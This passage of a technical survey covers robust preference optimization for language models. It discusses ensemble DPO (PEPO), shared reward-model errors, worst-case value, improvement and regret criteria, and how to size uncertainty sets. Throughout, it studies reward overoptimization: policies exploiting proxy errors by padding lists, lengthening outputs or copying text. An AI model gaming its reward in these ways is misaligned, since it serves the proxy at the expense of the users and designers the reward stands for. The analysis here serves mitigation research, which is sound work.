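DPO has no separate reward model to build an ensemble from. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* brings back explicit reward models and trains the policy so that differences in $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ match differences in a reward model's scores. Training against the worst of several reward models amounts to adding another KL term to the matching loss. Training remains as simple and supervised as in DPO because engineers can compute all the scores in advance.

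Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, instead train an ensemble of policies. Their method, pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization (PEPO), splits the comparisons into $L$ separate subsets and trains a DPO-style policy $\pi_\ell$ on each. Every such policy implies a reward of $\beta\log(\pi_\ell/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, plus an unknown constant for each prompt. PEPO removes the constant by subtracting the average implied reward of recorded responses to the same prompt from the other subsets. Write that average as $\beta\zeta_\ell(x)$. The reward for each response is then the lowest in the ensemble:

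$$r^-(x,y) = \beta\min_\ell\left[\log\frac{\pi_\ell(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \zeta_\ell(x)\right].$$

Inserting this reward into the exact RLHF solution, $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r^-/\beta}$, cancels the reference policy and leaves

$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \min_\ell\; \pi_\ell(y\mid x)\,e^{-\zeta_\ell(x)}.$$

A response is likely only if every policy in the ensemble gives it a reasonable probability. Suppose one policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30%, another gives them 10%, 60% and 30%, and the corrections $\zeta_\ell$ are zero. Taking the lowest probability for each response gives 10%, 10% and 30%, which rescales to 20%, 20% and 60%. This favors C, as in the reward-model example.

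PEPO can sample from the rescaled distribution without computing it. It draws a response from one of the policies and accepts it with probability equal to the ensemble's lowest probability for that response divided by the probability under the policy that produced it. In this example, it accepts half of all draws. Sampling takes longer when the policies disagree more, so Barla and colleagues also use a faster approximation that rescales the probabilities one token at a time.

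An ordinary DPO ensemble could contain extreme rewards, because the DPO loss on a comparison keeps falling as the implied reward difference grows. Barla and colleagues limit these differences to twice the range of the true reward. They also shift the DPO loss so that the same record of wins implies a smaller advantage.

Their guarantee covers problems with finitely many prompts and responses. Like χPO's guarantee, it requires the data to cover only the comparator, but it doesn't require the data to come from the reference policy. The proof relies on at least one policy underestimating each reward difference. It requires $L \ge \tfrac72\log(|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|^2/\delta)$ subsets, where $|\mathcal X|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of prompts and responses and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. The same number would follow if each policy independently had about a one in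 four chance of underestimating any given difference.

For 10 prompts with 10 responses each and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 35 subsets. Barla and colleagues instead tune $L$ in their language-model experiments, where two or three subsets were enough to avoid overoptimization. More subsets make it more likely that some policy is pessimistic, but leave each policy with less data. Barla and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest number that makes the ensemble pessimistic.

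### Errors that all the members share

An ensemble protects against an error only if at least one member does not make it. Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much reward models differ by pretraining five versions of T5, a Google language model, with different random seeds and fine-tuning each version five times on the same preferences. The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Models that shared their pretraining were more alike and tended to overrate the same responses. An ensemble whose members differ only in fine-tuning, like the one Coste and colleagues used, therefore gives a smaller uncertainty set than the number of members suggests.

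Even the models with different pretraining shared some errors. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble's average score, roughly 50% of the policy's answers did. On a summarization task, outputs doubled in length and copied more of the original text. Policies trained on individual members changed in the same direction, which suggests the members had similar errors.

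Eisenstein and colleagues used the average score in this test, but the minimum would not have removed a shared error. Write each model's score as

$$r_k(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + s(x,y) + e_k(x,y),$$

where $s$ is the error that all the members share and $e_k$ is the part specific to model $k$. The lowest score is then

$$\min_k r_k(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + s(x,y) + \min_k e_k(x,y).$$

Taking the minimum over the models leaves their shared error $s$ in full. The shared error also has no effect on the variance between models, so the variance penalty doesn't correct for it either. Suppose a needlessly long list has a true reward of 0.5, all the models overrate it by 1, and their individual errors are independent, mean-zero and normal with a standard deviation of 0.2. The lowest of five scores averages about 1.27, and the lowest of 100 still averages about 1.0, twice the true reward. Switching between the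 per-response minimum and the joint minimum does not help, because the true reward lies outside both sets. Optimization makes the problem worse by moving the policy towards responses with a large $s$.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the shared errors to how ensembles behave on unfamiliar inputs. Ensemble members tend to disagree about close calls, but far from the training data they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. When a policy moves into such a region, the members disagree little, so the uncertainty set is too narrow.

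More varied members would help, but pretraining several models takes far more compute than fine-tuning one model several times. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that even fine-tuned ensembles add considerable memory and computation. Some ensembles reduce these demands by sharing most of their parameters. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), in an earlier comparison, ensembles of low-rank adapters (small sets of extra weights trained separately for each member) reduced reward hacking more than ensembles that differ only in a linear output layer. The adapters all modify the same pretrained model, so the members can still share errors from its pretraining.

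A confidence set built from the comparisons does not solve this problem either. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that it accounts for the limited number of comparisons but not for errors in the pretrained model's representation of text. If a useful list and a padded one have the same features in a linear reward model, every reward function in the confidence ellipsoid gives them the same score.

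## Choosing between worst-case value, worst-case improvement and worst-case regret

The chosen policy depends on both the uncertainty set of plausible rewards and how we define the worst reward in that set. Let $V_r(\pi)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$.

| Criterion | Objective | A reward is bad for the policy if |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case value | $\max_\pi \min_{r} V_r(\pi)$ | the policy earns little |
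| Worst-case improvement | $\max_\pi \min_{r} \big[V_r(\pi) - V_r(\pi_{\text{base}})\big]$ | the policy gains little over the baseline, or loses to it |
| Worst-case regret | $\min_\pi \max_{r} \big[\max_{\pi'} V_r(\pi') - V_r(\pi)\big]$ | another policy would have earned much more |

The same set can lead to three different policies. The next table gives the best probabilities of A, B and C when the proxy scores are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, the baseline is uniform and there is no KL term.

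| Set | Value | Improvement | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ ball, radius 0.3 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.67, 0.33, 0) | (0.67, 0.33, 0) |
| $L_\infty$ ball, radius 0.5 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.6, 0.4, 0) |
| $L_1$ ball, radius 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.67, 0.33, 0) | (0.7, 0.3, 0) |

As before, an $L_\infty$ ball of any radius leaves the policy that maximizes worst-case value unchanged. Worst-case improvement and worst-case regret depend on the difference between two policies' values, so lowering every score equally has no effect on them, and the adversary has to lower some scores and raise others.

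### Improvement over a baseline

For the $L_\infty$ ball, the worst-case improvement is the proxy improvement minus $\alpha\sum_i |\pi_i - \pi_{\text{base},i}|$. Moving probability from one response to another changes two terms of this sum, so the move is worthwhile only if the scores differ by more than $2\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the required gap is 1.0, but the largest gap, between A and C, is 0.8, so the policy stays at the baseline. At $\alpha = 0.3$ the required gap is 0.6, so C's third of the probability moves to A, while B keeps its third. The guaranteed improvement is $(0.8 - 0.6)/3$, or about 0.07.

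The baseline improves on itself by zero under every reward, so the best worst-case improvement is never negative. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) uses this to find policies that are safe to deploy in place of an existing one. The paper contrasts this approach with a common test that accepts a new policy only if its worst-case value exceeds the baseline's best-case value. In the $L_\infty$ example with radius 0.3, the value of the uniform baseline could be as high as 0.97, and the value of the policy that always answers with A could be as low as 0.70. The test would reject every policy, including the baseline, because it evaluates the new policy and the baseline under different rewards.

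An example from their paper also shows how improvement and value can conflict. The uncertainty there is about transitions, but only the payoffs matter here.

| | Payoff under model 1 | Payoff under model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 |
| Action 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Action 2 | 2 | 2 |

Action 2 has the best worst-case value, 2, but is no better than the baseline under model 1. Choosing each action half the time improves on the baseline by 0.5 under both models, although its worst-case value is only 1.5.

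Petrik and colleagues prove that when transitions are uncertain, even finding the worst model for a fixed policy is NP-hard. As with worst-case value, uncertain rewards are easier to handle than uncertain transitions. The paper's practical algorithm assumes that the baseline's transitions are known exactly, which reduces the problem to an ordinary robust MDP. Similarly, if every plausible reward gives the baseline the same value, worst-case improvement and worst-case value select the same policy.

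*Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out another advantage of relative objectives. When a method controls pessimism with a tunable penalty, a relative objective guarantees improvement at every penalty weight, while an absolute objective guarantees it only at some. In RLHF, noisy labels weaken this guarantee because the true reward $r^*$ rarely has the lowest training loss. Liu, Lu and colleagues weight the KL-penalized improvement by $\eta$ against the training loss $\mathcal{L}$. If the baseline is the reference policy, comparing their objective at the trained and reference policies shows that the trained policy can be worse than the baseline by at most $(\mathcal{L}(r^*) - \mathcal{L}(\hat r))/\eta$, where $\hat r$ is the reward with the lowest training loss.

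The baseline determines what the policy does when the evidence is inconclusive. In the $L_\infty$ example with radius 0.3, if the baseline always answers with B, so does the resulting policy. If the baseline always answers with C, the resulting policy always answers with A and has a guaranteed improvement of 0.2, but a guarantee of beating C is not very useful. A stronger baseline makes the guarantee more useful but leaves less room for improvement. The designer also can't simply choose an ideal policy as the baseline because, as Barla and colleagues note, the theory behind Liu, Lu and colleagues' method requires that the baseline not give any response far more probability than the data source did.

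### Regret when the reward is uncertain

Regret does not require choosing a baseline, because it compares the policy with whichever policy would have been best under the same reward. A maximum regret of 0.21 means that no policy can beat the chosen one by more than 0.21 under any plausible reward. This bound does not guarantee an improvement over the model already in use.

*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) traces the minimax regret criterion to a 1951 paper by Leonard Savage. The criterion was originally used for uncertainty about the state of the world, and *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) describes its use for uncertain preferences as recent. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2009) applied it to MDPs with uncertain rewards and noted that Savage had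 suggested the criterion without endorsing it. Their starting point was that people find it hard to express their preferences as exact numbers. They therefore kept a set of rewards that satisfy known linear constraints, and narrowed it by asking users whether particular rewards exceed particular bounds.

Regan and Boutilier argue that worst-case value is too conservative because it may evaluate a policy under a reward for which no policy could have done well. With regret, a reward counts against a policy only if another policy would have earned more under it. Maximum regret also bounds the improvement in the policy that more questions about the reward could bring, so it helps decide when to stop asking.

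Minimax regret is hard to compute. Regan and Boutilier keep a short list of rewards, each paired with the policy that is best under it, and use a linear program to find the policy with the least regret against the list. A second program searches the whole set for the reward that gives that policy the most regret and adds it to the list. The two steps repeat until the search finds no reward that causes more regret. Each search takes a lot of computation because it has a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair, and the Bellman equation can't be used instead, for the same reason as with coupled sets.

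Xu and Mannor proved that minimizing worst-case regret is NP-hard, according to Regan and Boutilier's *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (2010). That paper speeds up the search by considering only rival policies that are optimal for some reward in the set. For a fixed rival, finding the worst reward takes only a small linear program, but there can be very many rivals. In MDPs with 64 states, the average number of rivals grew from about 2 to 6,116 as the number of reward parameters rose from 2 to 8, and the time to find them all grew from about a second to 22 hours. Regan and Boutilier's later paper, *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, therefore adds and removes rivals as the user answers questions, instead of finding them all first.

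### A closed form for one prompt

For a single prompt, the best policy in hindsight always gives the same response, so computing regret only requires comparing the policy with each possible response. Wang and colleagues use this to make minimizing worst-case regret practical for RLHF. They give each prompt its own error budget and assume that the policy can choose its responses to each prompt independently. The problem then separates into one problem per prompt, and combining the solutions gives an optimal policy overall. A language model can only approximate this policy because it shares parameters across prompts.

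Fix a rival response $i$, and let $e_i$ be the policy that always gives it. If the reward is $\hat r + \Delta$ with $\|\Delta\|_p \le \alpha$, the policy's shortfall is $(e_i - \pi)\cdot(\hat r + \Delta)$. The same inequality that gave the dual-norm penalties shows how much the error can add, and the adversary then picks the worst rival:

$$\max_{\|\Delta\|_p \le \alpha} \text{regret} = \max_i \Big\{ \hat r_i - \pi\cdot\hat r + \alpha\,\|e_i - \pi\|_q \Big\}, \qquad \tfrac1p + \tfrac1q = 1.$$

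For the $L_1$ ball, $q = \infty$ and the last norm is $1 - \pi_i$. Worst-case regret becomes

$$\alpha + \max_i\big(\hat r_i - \alpha\pi_i\big) - \pi\cdot\hat r.$$

The adversary can reach this maximum by raising the reward of a single response by the full $\alpha$, choosing one that scores well but has little probability under the policy. The value adversary instead lowers the reward of the policy's most probable response.

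In the example with $\alpha = 0.5$, if the policy always answers with A, the adversary raises B's reward to 1.3 and the regret is 0.3. If the policy splits its probability equally between A and B, the adversary raises A's reward to 1.5. The policy's expected reward is then 1.15, so the regret is 0.35. The best policy has the same regret whichever answer's reward the adversary raises. It answers with A 70% of the time and with B 30% of the time, so $\hat r_i - \alpha\pi_i$ is 0.65 for both, and its worst-case regret is 0.21.

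Wang and colleagues prove that the solution always has this form, which they call water-filling. Number the responses from the highest score to the lowest. There is a threshold $t$ such that

$$\pi_i = \frac{\max(\hat r_i - t,\, 0)}{\alpha} \quad\text{for } i \ge 2, \qquad \pi_1 = 1 - \sum_{i \ge 2} \pi_i.$$

As the radius grows, the threshold $t$ falls and more responses get some probability. Two conditions determine how far it falls. First, lowering $t$ slightly moves probability from the top response to the others above the threshold, which is worthwhile only while the sum of their gaps, $\hat r_1 - \hat r_i$, is at most $\alpha$. Second, $t$ can't go below $t_0$, the level at which the scores' excesses over $t_0$, including the top response's, add up to $\alpha$. Here $t = t_0 = 0.65$, so B gets probability $0.15/0.5 = 0.3$.

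With worst-case value, the policy jumps from always answering with A to an equal split when the radius passes 0.2. With regret, B's share is $0.5 - 0.1/\alpha$ for a radius $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 1.4, so it grows smoothly from zero. At a radius of 2, the regret policy chooses A 50% of the time, B 40% and C 10%, while the value policy chooses each a third of the time.

The shape of the set can also matter less under regret. For the $L_\infty$ ball, $\|e_i - \pi\|_1 = 2(1 - \pi_i)$, so it gives the same policy as an $L_1$ ball with twice the radius. Under worst-case value, these two balls gave the most different policies of the three.

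### The bonus in grouped training

A designer can minimize worst-case regret with ordinary policy-gradient training by adding a bonus of $\alpha$ to the reward of the response with the largest $\hat r_i - \alpha\pi_i$. If the policy always answers with A, the bonus goes to B and raises its training reward to 1.3, so B's probability grows. Once that probability passes 30%, the bonus switches to A.

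A language model has too many possible responses to find the one with the largest value, so Wang and colleagues spread the bonus across responses in proportion to $e^{(\hat r_i - \alpha\pi_i)/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a temperature. They estimate the shares from groups of sampled responses and add the bonus to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and scores each one relative to the group's average. The method adds little computation to GRPO because the model already calculates the probabilities of the responses it generates.

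The approximation is hard to justify for text. Its error bound is $\tau\log n$, where $n$ is the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, $\log n$ is about 1,080, so at the paper's setting of $\tau = 2$ the bound exceeds 2,000 reward points. The exact adversary also tends to raise the rewards of responses that the policy rarely samples.

Because the probability of a complete response is tiny, the implementation divides each response's probability by the group's total. The formula as printed makes every bonus in the group very small if one response is far less likely than the rest. For example, if two responses have equal scores but one is a million times less likely than the other, neither bonus exceeds about two millionths of the group-level budget. Probabilities of complete responses can easily differ by more than a factor of a million,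 so the strength of the correction may depend on how the code scales them.

### When the proxy ranks responses correctly

Wang and colleagues prove that, for an $L_1$ ball of any radius, the policy that minimizes worst-case regret earns at least as much true reward as the policy that maximizes worst-case value. They assume that the proxy scores are all different and that the true reward is an increasing function of the proxy score, so the proxy ranks responses correctly even if its scale is wrong.

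The proof shows that, for every $k$, the regret policy gives the $k$ highest-scoring responses at least as much total probability as the value policy does. If higher-scoring responses are better, the regret policy's expected reward is therefore at least as high. In the example with radius 0.5, the regret policy gives the top response 70% and the value policy gives it 50%, while both give the top two a combined 100%. When the scores are exactly right, the expected reward is 0.94 for the regret policy and 0.90 for the value policy.

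But if the ranking is right, the ordinary policy that always gives the top response does at least as well as both, so robustness isn't needed. The comparison of probabilities in the proof doesn't depend on the true reward, so if the proxy ranks the responses in exactly the wrong order, the same argument shows that the value policy does at least as well as the regret policy.

The evidence on overoptimization contradicts the theorem's premise. If the proxy ranked responses correctly for every prompt, increasing $n$ in best-of-$n$ sampling could never lower the expected true reward, but it did lower the gold score in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. In the main experiment by Wang and colleagues, the proxy agreed with the gold reward model on 85.7% of pairs, so it misranked about one pair in seven. Even that average is a poor guide to the proxy's accuracy on the unusual responses that optimization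 finds.

Suppose the example also includes such a response, D, with a proxy score of 10 and a true reward of 0, and that the scores of A, B and C are correct. The $L_1$ ball of radius 10 around the proxy then contains the true reward. The value policy gives D, A and B a third of the time each and earns a true reward of 0.6. The regret policy gives D 98% of the time and A 2% of the time, and earns 0.02. Its regret of 0.98 equals its worst-case regret, so its guarantee still holds. It gives D so often because the ball also contains a reward of 20 for D, under which a policy that rarely gave D would have very large regret. Centring the ball on the proxy makes underrating and overrating equally plausible, but a response selected for its high score is more likely to be overrated.

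Regret can also ignore which response has been tested. Barla and colleagues describe two responses with nearly equal scores, the slightly higher of which is much more uncertain, as a case where a method should take uncertainty into account. In the earlier example where A's score could be wrong by 0.4 and B's by 0.1, independently of each other, the value policy always answers with B. The regret policy answers with A with probability $a$, and its two worst cases are

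$$(1.4 - 0.7)(1-a) = 0.7(1-a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (0.9 - 0.6)\,a = 0.3a.$$

The two worst cases are equal at $a = 0.7$. If A could instead be wrong by 0.1 and B by 0.4, the policy still answers with A 70% of the time, because both worst cases depend only on the sum of the two errors. If the set allows overrating but not underrating, it matters again which response is more uncertain. The policy then answers with A 60% of the time when A's score is the more uncertain one and 100% of the time when B's is.

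Wang and colleagues give a second argument, based on coverage. They compare policies within a limited distance of the initial one and bound how far each robust policy can fall short of the best. For worst-case value, the bound depends on how well the data cover the best policy. For regret, it depends on the differences between the best policy and its rivals, so any exposure they share to poorly covered responses cancels out. This helps when the plausible rivals are similar. However, the regret bound must account for every policy that is best under some reward in the set, and a single poorly covered rival can make it looser than the bound for worst-case value.

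### When the loss itself matters

Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. Declining to answer scores 0 under every plausible reward, while a specific answer scores 10 under one reward and −8 under another. The worst-case regret is 10 for declining and 8 for answering, and the policy that minimizes worst-case regret randomizes between them, answering 56% of the time. The policy that maximizes worst-case value always declines. Under the regret criterion, missing a benefit of 10 is worse than causing a harm of 8. This makes sense if gains and losses offset each other over many users, but not if the harm is unacceptable in itself.

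The worst-case value can also help decide whether to release a model. Regret can't, because a policy that causes serious harm under some reward has zero regret under that reward if every alternative would have been at least as harmful. Regret also depends on the scale of the rewards. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that multiplying a reward by ten multiplies the regret by ten without changing which policy is best, and proposes measuring the proportion of attainable value lost instead. It also proves that if the set of rewards is large enough and the agent can't learn more about the true one, no policy can guarantee losing less than half of the attainable value.

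Decision theorists raise the more general objection that, under minimax regret, removing an option can change the choice among those that remain. In an example from *Choice Structures in Games* (2023), a player is indifferent between three of four actions, but when one of the three is removed, she strictly prefers one of the other two. This never happens with worst-case expected value. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) treats this dependence on the available options as a well-known property of regret and derives a version of the criterion from modified axioms, so the dependence isn't necessarily a mistake. For a language model, though, the options include every possible text, so a response that nobody would want to deploy can affect the choice between two sensible ones if it scores highly under some reward in the set.

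Worst-case value also has a practical problem, because comparisons between responses do not determine where zero lies on the reward scale. In the medicine example, declining provides a natural zero, so worst-case value equals worst-case improvement over a policy that always declines. Using that baseline in RLHF would require enough labelled comparisons between declining and answering, across enough kinds of prompts, to estimate the difference in reward.

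## Choosing the size of the set

If the uncertainty set is too small, it may leave out the true reward, and then the worst-case value is no longer a lower bound on the policy's true reward. If the set is too large, it contains so many other rewards that the proxy has no influence on the policy.

When responses A, B and C score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, the policy with the highest worst-case value over an $L_1$ ball of radius $\alpha$ around those scores depends on $\alpha$. It answers with A alone when $\alpha$ is below 0.2, with A and B equally often when $\alpha$ is between 0.2 and 1.4, and with all three equally often when $\alpha$ is above 1.4. Wang and colleagues prove that, in general, the best policy splits its probability equally among the $m$ highest-scoring responses, where $m$ maximizes their average score minus $\alpha/m$. A response therefore joins the split once $\alpha$ exceeds the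 sum of the gaps between its score and each higher score, which for C is $0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4$.

Suppose the proxy overrates A by 0.5, so that the true rewards are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2.

| Radius | Policy | Worst-case value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | A and B equally | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | A and B equally | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 1.0 | A and B equally | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 2.0 | A, B and C equally | 0.00 | 0.50 |

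The ball contains the true reward only if its radius is at least 0.5. A radius of 0.3 makes the guarantee false but gives the same policy as 0.5, so a set that is somewhat too small can still produce a good policy. At 2.0 the guarantee is true but useless, and the policy does no better than one optimized for the proxy alone.

### What happens when the set is very large

The policy at a very large radius depends on the shape and the criterion.

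| Set and criterion | Policy at a very large radius |
|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ ball, worst-case value | The highest-scoring response, as at any other radius |
| $L_1$ or $L_2$ ball, worst-case value | Uniform over all responses |
| $L_1$ or $L_\infty$ ball, worst-case regret | Uniform over all responses |
| Any of these balls, worst-case improvement | The baseline policy |
| KL or mean-squared-error set | The reference policy |

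The regret policy gradually approaches the uniform policy as the radius grows. Wang and colleagues show that once every response has nonzero probability, response $i$ gets probability $1/n + (\hat r_i - \bar r)/\alpha$, where $n$ is the number of responses and $\bar r$ is their average score. At a radius of 10, A, B and C get about 37%, 35% and 29%.

For a language model, a uniform policy over all possible texts would produce random strings of tokens, so a larger radius is not automatically safer. It is safer only if the designer would be willing to deploy the resulting policy. This is a good reason to use a set or criterion that leads back to the reference policy or a trusted baseline.

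With the mean-squared-error set, the useful radius also has a simple upper limit, which is the standard deviation of the proxy scores under the reference policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a policy's proxy improvement is at most this standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. If the radius $\varepsilon$ is larger than the limit, the penalty outweighs every possible gain, and the policy stays exactly at the reference. This makes sense because if the proxy's errors can be as large as its variation, the true reward may be the same for every response. In the example, the limit is 0.34 with a uniform reference policy.

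### A radius from the number of comparisons

The confidence sets described earlier have formulas for their size. The radius of the ellipsoid is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{(d + \log(1/\delta))/n}$, where $d$ is now the number of reward parameters, $n$ the number of comparisons and $\delta$ the allowed probability of failure. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the radius. The confidence level hardly changes the radius when $d$ is large. With 4,096 parameters, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence raises $d + \log(1/\delta)$ only from 4,099 to 4,103.

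The number of parameters matters much more. Under the normal approximation, the 95% ellipsoid for two parameters extends 2.45 standard errors from its centre in each direction, but the one for 4,096 parameters extends about 65. Making up the difference takes roughly 700 times as many comparisons. The set has to be this large because the optimizer can exploit an error in any direction. If the designer instead fixed a list of 1,000 candidate policies before seeing the data, a lower bound 3.9 standard errors below each estimated improvement would be enough for 95% confidence that all 1,000 bounds hold.

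In the penalized objective of Xu, Kang and colleagues, a weight $\eta$ takes the place of the radius. It divides the reward model's prediction loss, so a larger $\eta$ means more pessimism. For rewards between $-R$ and $R$, their theorem sets

$$\eta = \frac{2\sqrt{6\,\log(N/\delta)}}{(1+e^{R})^2\,\sqrt{n}},$$

where $N$ is the number of rewards needed to approximate every reward in the model class. (This weight suits an average loss per comparison, although the paper defines the loss as a sum.)

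Xu, Kang and colleagues use a reward model with about a billion parameters. If $\log N$ is also about a billion, then with 100,000 comparisons and $R = 1$, the formula gives $\eta \approx 35$. The theorem's bound on the policy's shortfall would then be more than 800, although the rewards span only 2. In their experiments, they set $\eta = 0.1$ and cite the setup in the direct preference optimization paper. The citation doesn't justify the value, because that method has a KL coefficient but no weight on pessimism.

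The statistical approach doesn't need a gold model, but it depends on the effective number of parameters, which nobody knows how to determine for a large neural network.

### Errors that more comparisons do not reduce

These formulas cover sampling error, the error from having a limited number of labels, but not systematic rater error, which occurs when labellers consistently prefer something other than what the designer wants. Wang and colleagues cite *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024), which argues that human raters give too much credit to stylistic features such as assertiveness.

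Suppose A's true advantage over B is 0.26, but A is longer and labellers' preference for length adds 0.15. The fitted advantage then converges to 0.41. With the earlier standard error of $2/\sqrt n$, the usual 95% range changes with $n$ as follows.

| Comparisons | Half-width of the range | Chance that it contains 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.39 | 88% |
| 400 | 0.20 | 68% |
| 1,600 | 0.10 | 15% |
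| 10,000 | 0.04 | Almost 0% |

The set therefore needs an allowance that doesn't shrink with $n$, preferably only in the direction of the suspected bias. If we enlarge a set by adding every error in a second set to every error in the first, the two penalties add. For example, suppose labellers may overrate every extra 100 words by up to 0.1. A policy whose answers average 150 words more than the baseline's then gets an extra deduction of 0.15, however many comparisons there are. Enlarging the whole ellipsoid to cover the same bias would also increase the penalty on changes unrelated to length.

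To decide how large this allowance should be, the designer needs better judgments on at least a sample of responses, such as ratings from experts or from people with time to check the facts. The designer can't work out the size by collecting more labels from the same people.

### A pilot study

Wang and colleagues propose a pilot study to measure the proxy's errors. They sample the initial policy's responses to a small set of prompts and score them with both the proxy and a stronger gold model. The sum of the absolute differences between the two scores for each prompt gives a first estimate of the $L_1$ radius. Because nobody can score every possible text, they rescale the radius to the group of responses that the algorithm samples for each prompt.

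The experiments use groups of 16 responses and a default fixed radius of 40, or 2.5 points per response. This radius allows an average error about as large as the policy's gain in proxy reward by the time its gold reward peaked.

The designer has to put the scores on a common scale before comparing them. If the gold model scores every response 3 points higher than the proxy, both models rank the responses identically, but the estimated radius for a group of 16 is 48.

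The main obstacle is that a team with a reliable gold model could train on its scores directly, unless using it that often is too expensive. Human experts could replace it in a small pilot study, but they usually give comparisons or coarse ratings, which the team would have to convert into reward differences. A gold model can also have systematic errors. The one in this experiment was trained on Anthropic's public preference data, so its scores may reflect those labellers' biases. The pilot responses also come from the initial policy, so the study provides little information about the proxy's errors on the unusual responses that appear later in optimization.

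### A radius that grows with drift

To account for those later errors, Wang and colleagues let the radius grow as the policy moves away from the reference policy:

$$\alpha(x) = \alpha_0 + \nu\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Their justification uses the variational formula for KL divergence. Let $h(x,y) = |\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)|$ be the size of the proxy's error. Setting $g = h/\nu$ in the formula gives

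$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h] \;\le\; \nu\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \nu \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{h/\nu}\big].$$

The last term depends on the reference policy but not on the trained one, so Wang and colleagues treat it as the constant $\alpha_0$.

That constant is hard to estimate because it depends on $\nu$ and on rare errors. For the earlier one-in-a-million error of 10 points, the last term is 8.6 at $\nu = 0.1$ but about 0.02 at $\nu = 1$. A pilot study with a few thousand responses would almost certainly not include the error.

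Another problem is that the inequality bounds the average error over the policy's responses, while the $L_1$ radius limits the sum of the errors over all responses. If the proxy is wrong by 0.4 on each of a million responses, the average error is 0.4 and the sum is 400,000. The inequality therefore supports the general idea of a growing radius but doesn't show that the ball contains the true reward.

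Subtracting the bound from the proxy value would give $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \nu D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ minus a constant, which is the ordinary RLHF objective with $\nu$ as the KL coefficient. Wang and colleagues instead hold the radius fixed during each update, so the policy incurs no direct penalty for drifting, but drifting gives the adversary a larger budget in the next update.

In the reported runs, Wang and colleagues left out $\alpha_0$ and set the radius to $\nu$ times the KL divergence averaged over the last 20 updates. The adversary therefore has no budget at the start of training, even though the proxy already makes errors on the reference policy's responses. They tried values of $\nu$ from 0.5 to 10 and chose 10. At the KL divergence where gold reward peaked, about 32, this gives a radius of about 320, eight times their fixed radius. Since 10 was the largest value they tried, the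 best value may be higher.

The KL divergence is easy to measure during training, but choosing $\nu$ again requires a gold model. Wang and colleagues tuned it on held-out prompts using the same gold model that later produced the reported results. The paper describes only a training and a validation split, so the tuning and test prompts also appear to be the same. Picking the best of many settings on the test data makes the result look somewhat better than it would on new prompts. Like the KL penalty, this radius does not depend on which responses labellers have compared.

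### Searching over the assumed correlation

For the set of rewards that correlate with the proxy, the assumed correlation $c$ determines how pessimistic the optimization is. Liu, Sun and Zheng trained a policy for each of several values of $c$ and kept the one with the best worst-case return. They note that there is no principled way to choose $c$ yet.

The difficulty is that the worst-case return depends on $c$ itself. In the example with A, B and C, the max-min policy is the same for every positive correlation below about 0.97. But assuming a better proxy is enough to raise its guaranteed improvement from 0.22 standard deviations of the true reward at $c = 0.3$ to 0.44 at $c = 0.6$ and 0.66 at $c = 0.9$.

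In general, the worst-case return rises with $c$ for any policy that earns more proxy reward than the reference policy. If Liu, Sun and Zheng scored each policy at its own $c$ and solved each problem exactly, the search would always select the largest value tried. A search over the radius of a ball would always select zero, as the falling worst-case values in the first table suggest. Scoring all the policies at one common $c$ doesn't help either, because the policy trained for that value scores highest by definition.

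In three of the five environments, the search selected values of only 0.3 or 0.4. If the search did score each policy at its own $c$, these low values must partly reflect imperfect training or errors in estimating how far each policy had moved from the reference policy. Neither would be evidence of how well the proxy correlates with the true reward.

A better approach is to estimate the correlation from data not used in training. With 400 independent ratings of the reference policy's responses and a correlation of 0.4, the standard error is about 0.04. Noisy ratings make the estimate too low. If the true correlation is 0.8 and half the variance in the ratings is noise, the measured correlation will be about 0.57, so the designer also needs repeated ratings of the same responses to estimate the noise. The estimate applies only to responses like those of the reference policy, but the correlation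 that defines the set is limited in the same way.

### Using the KL coefficient

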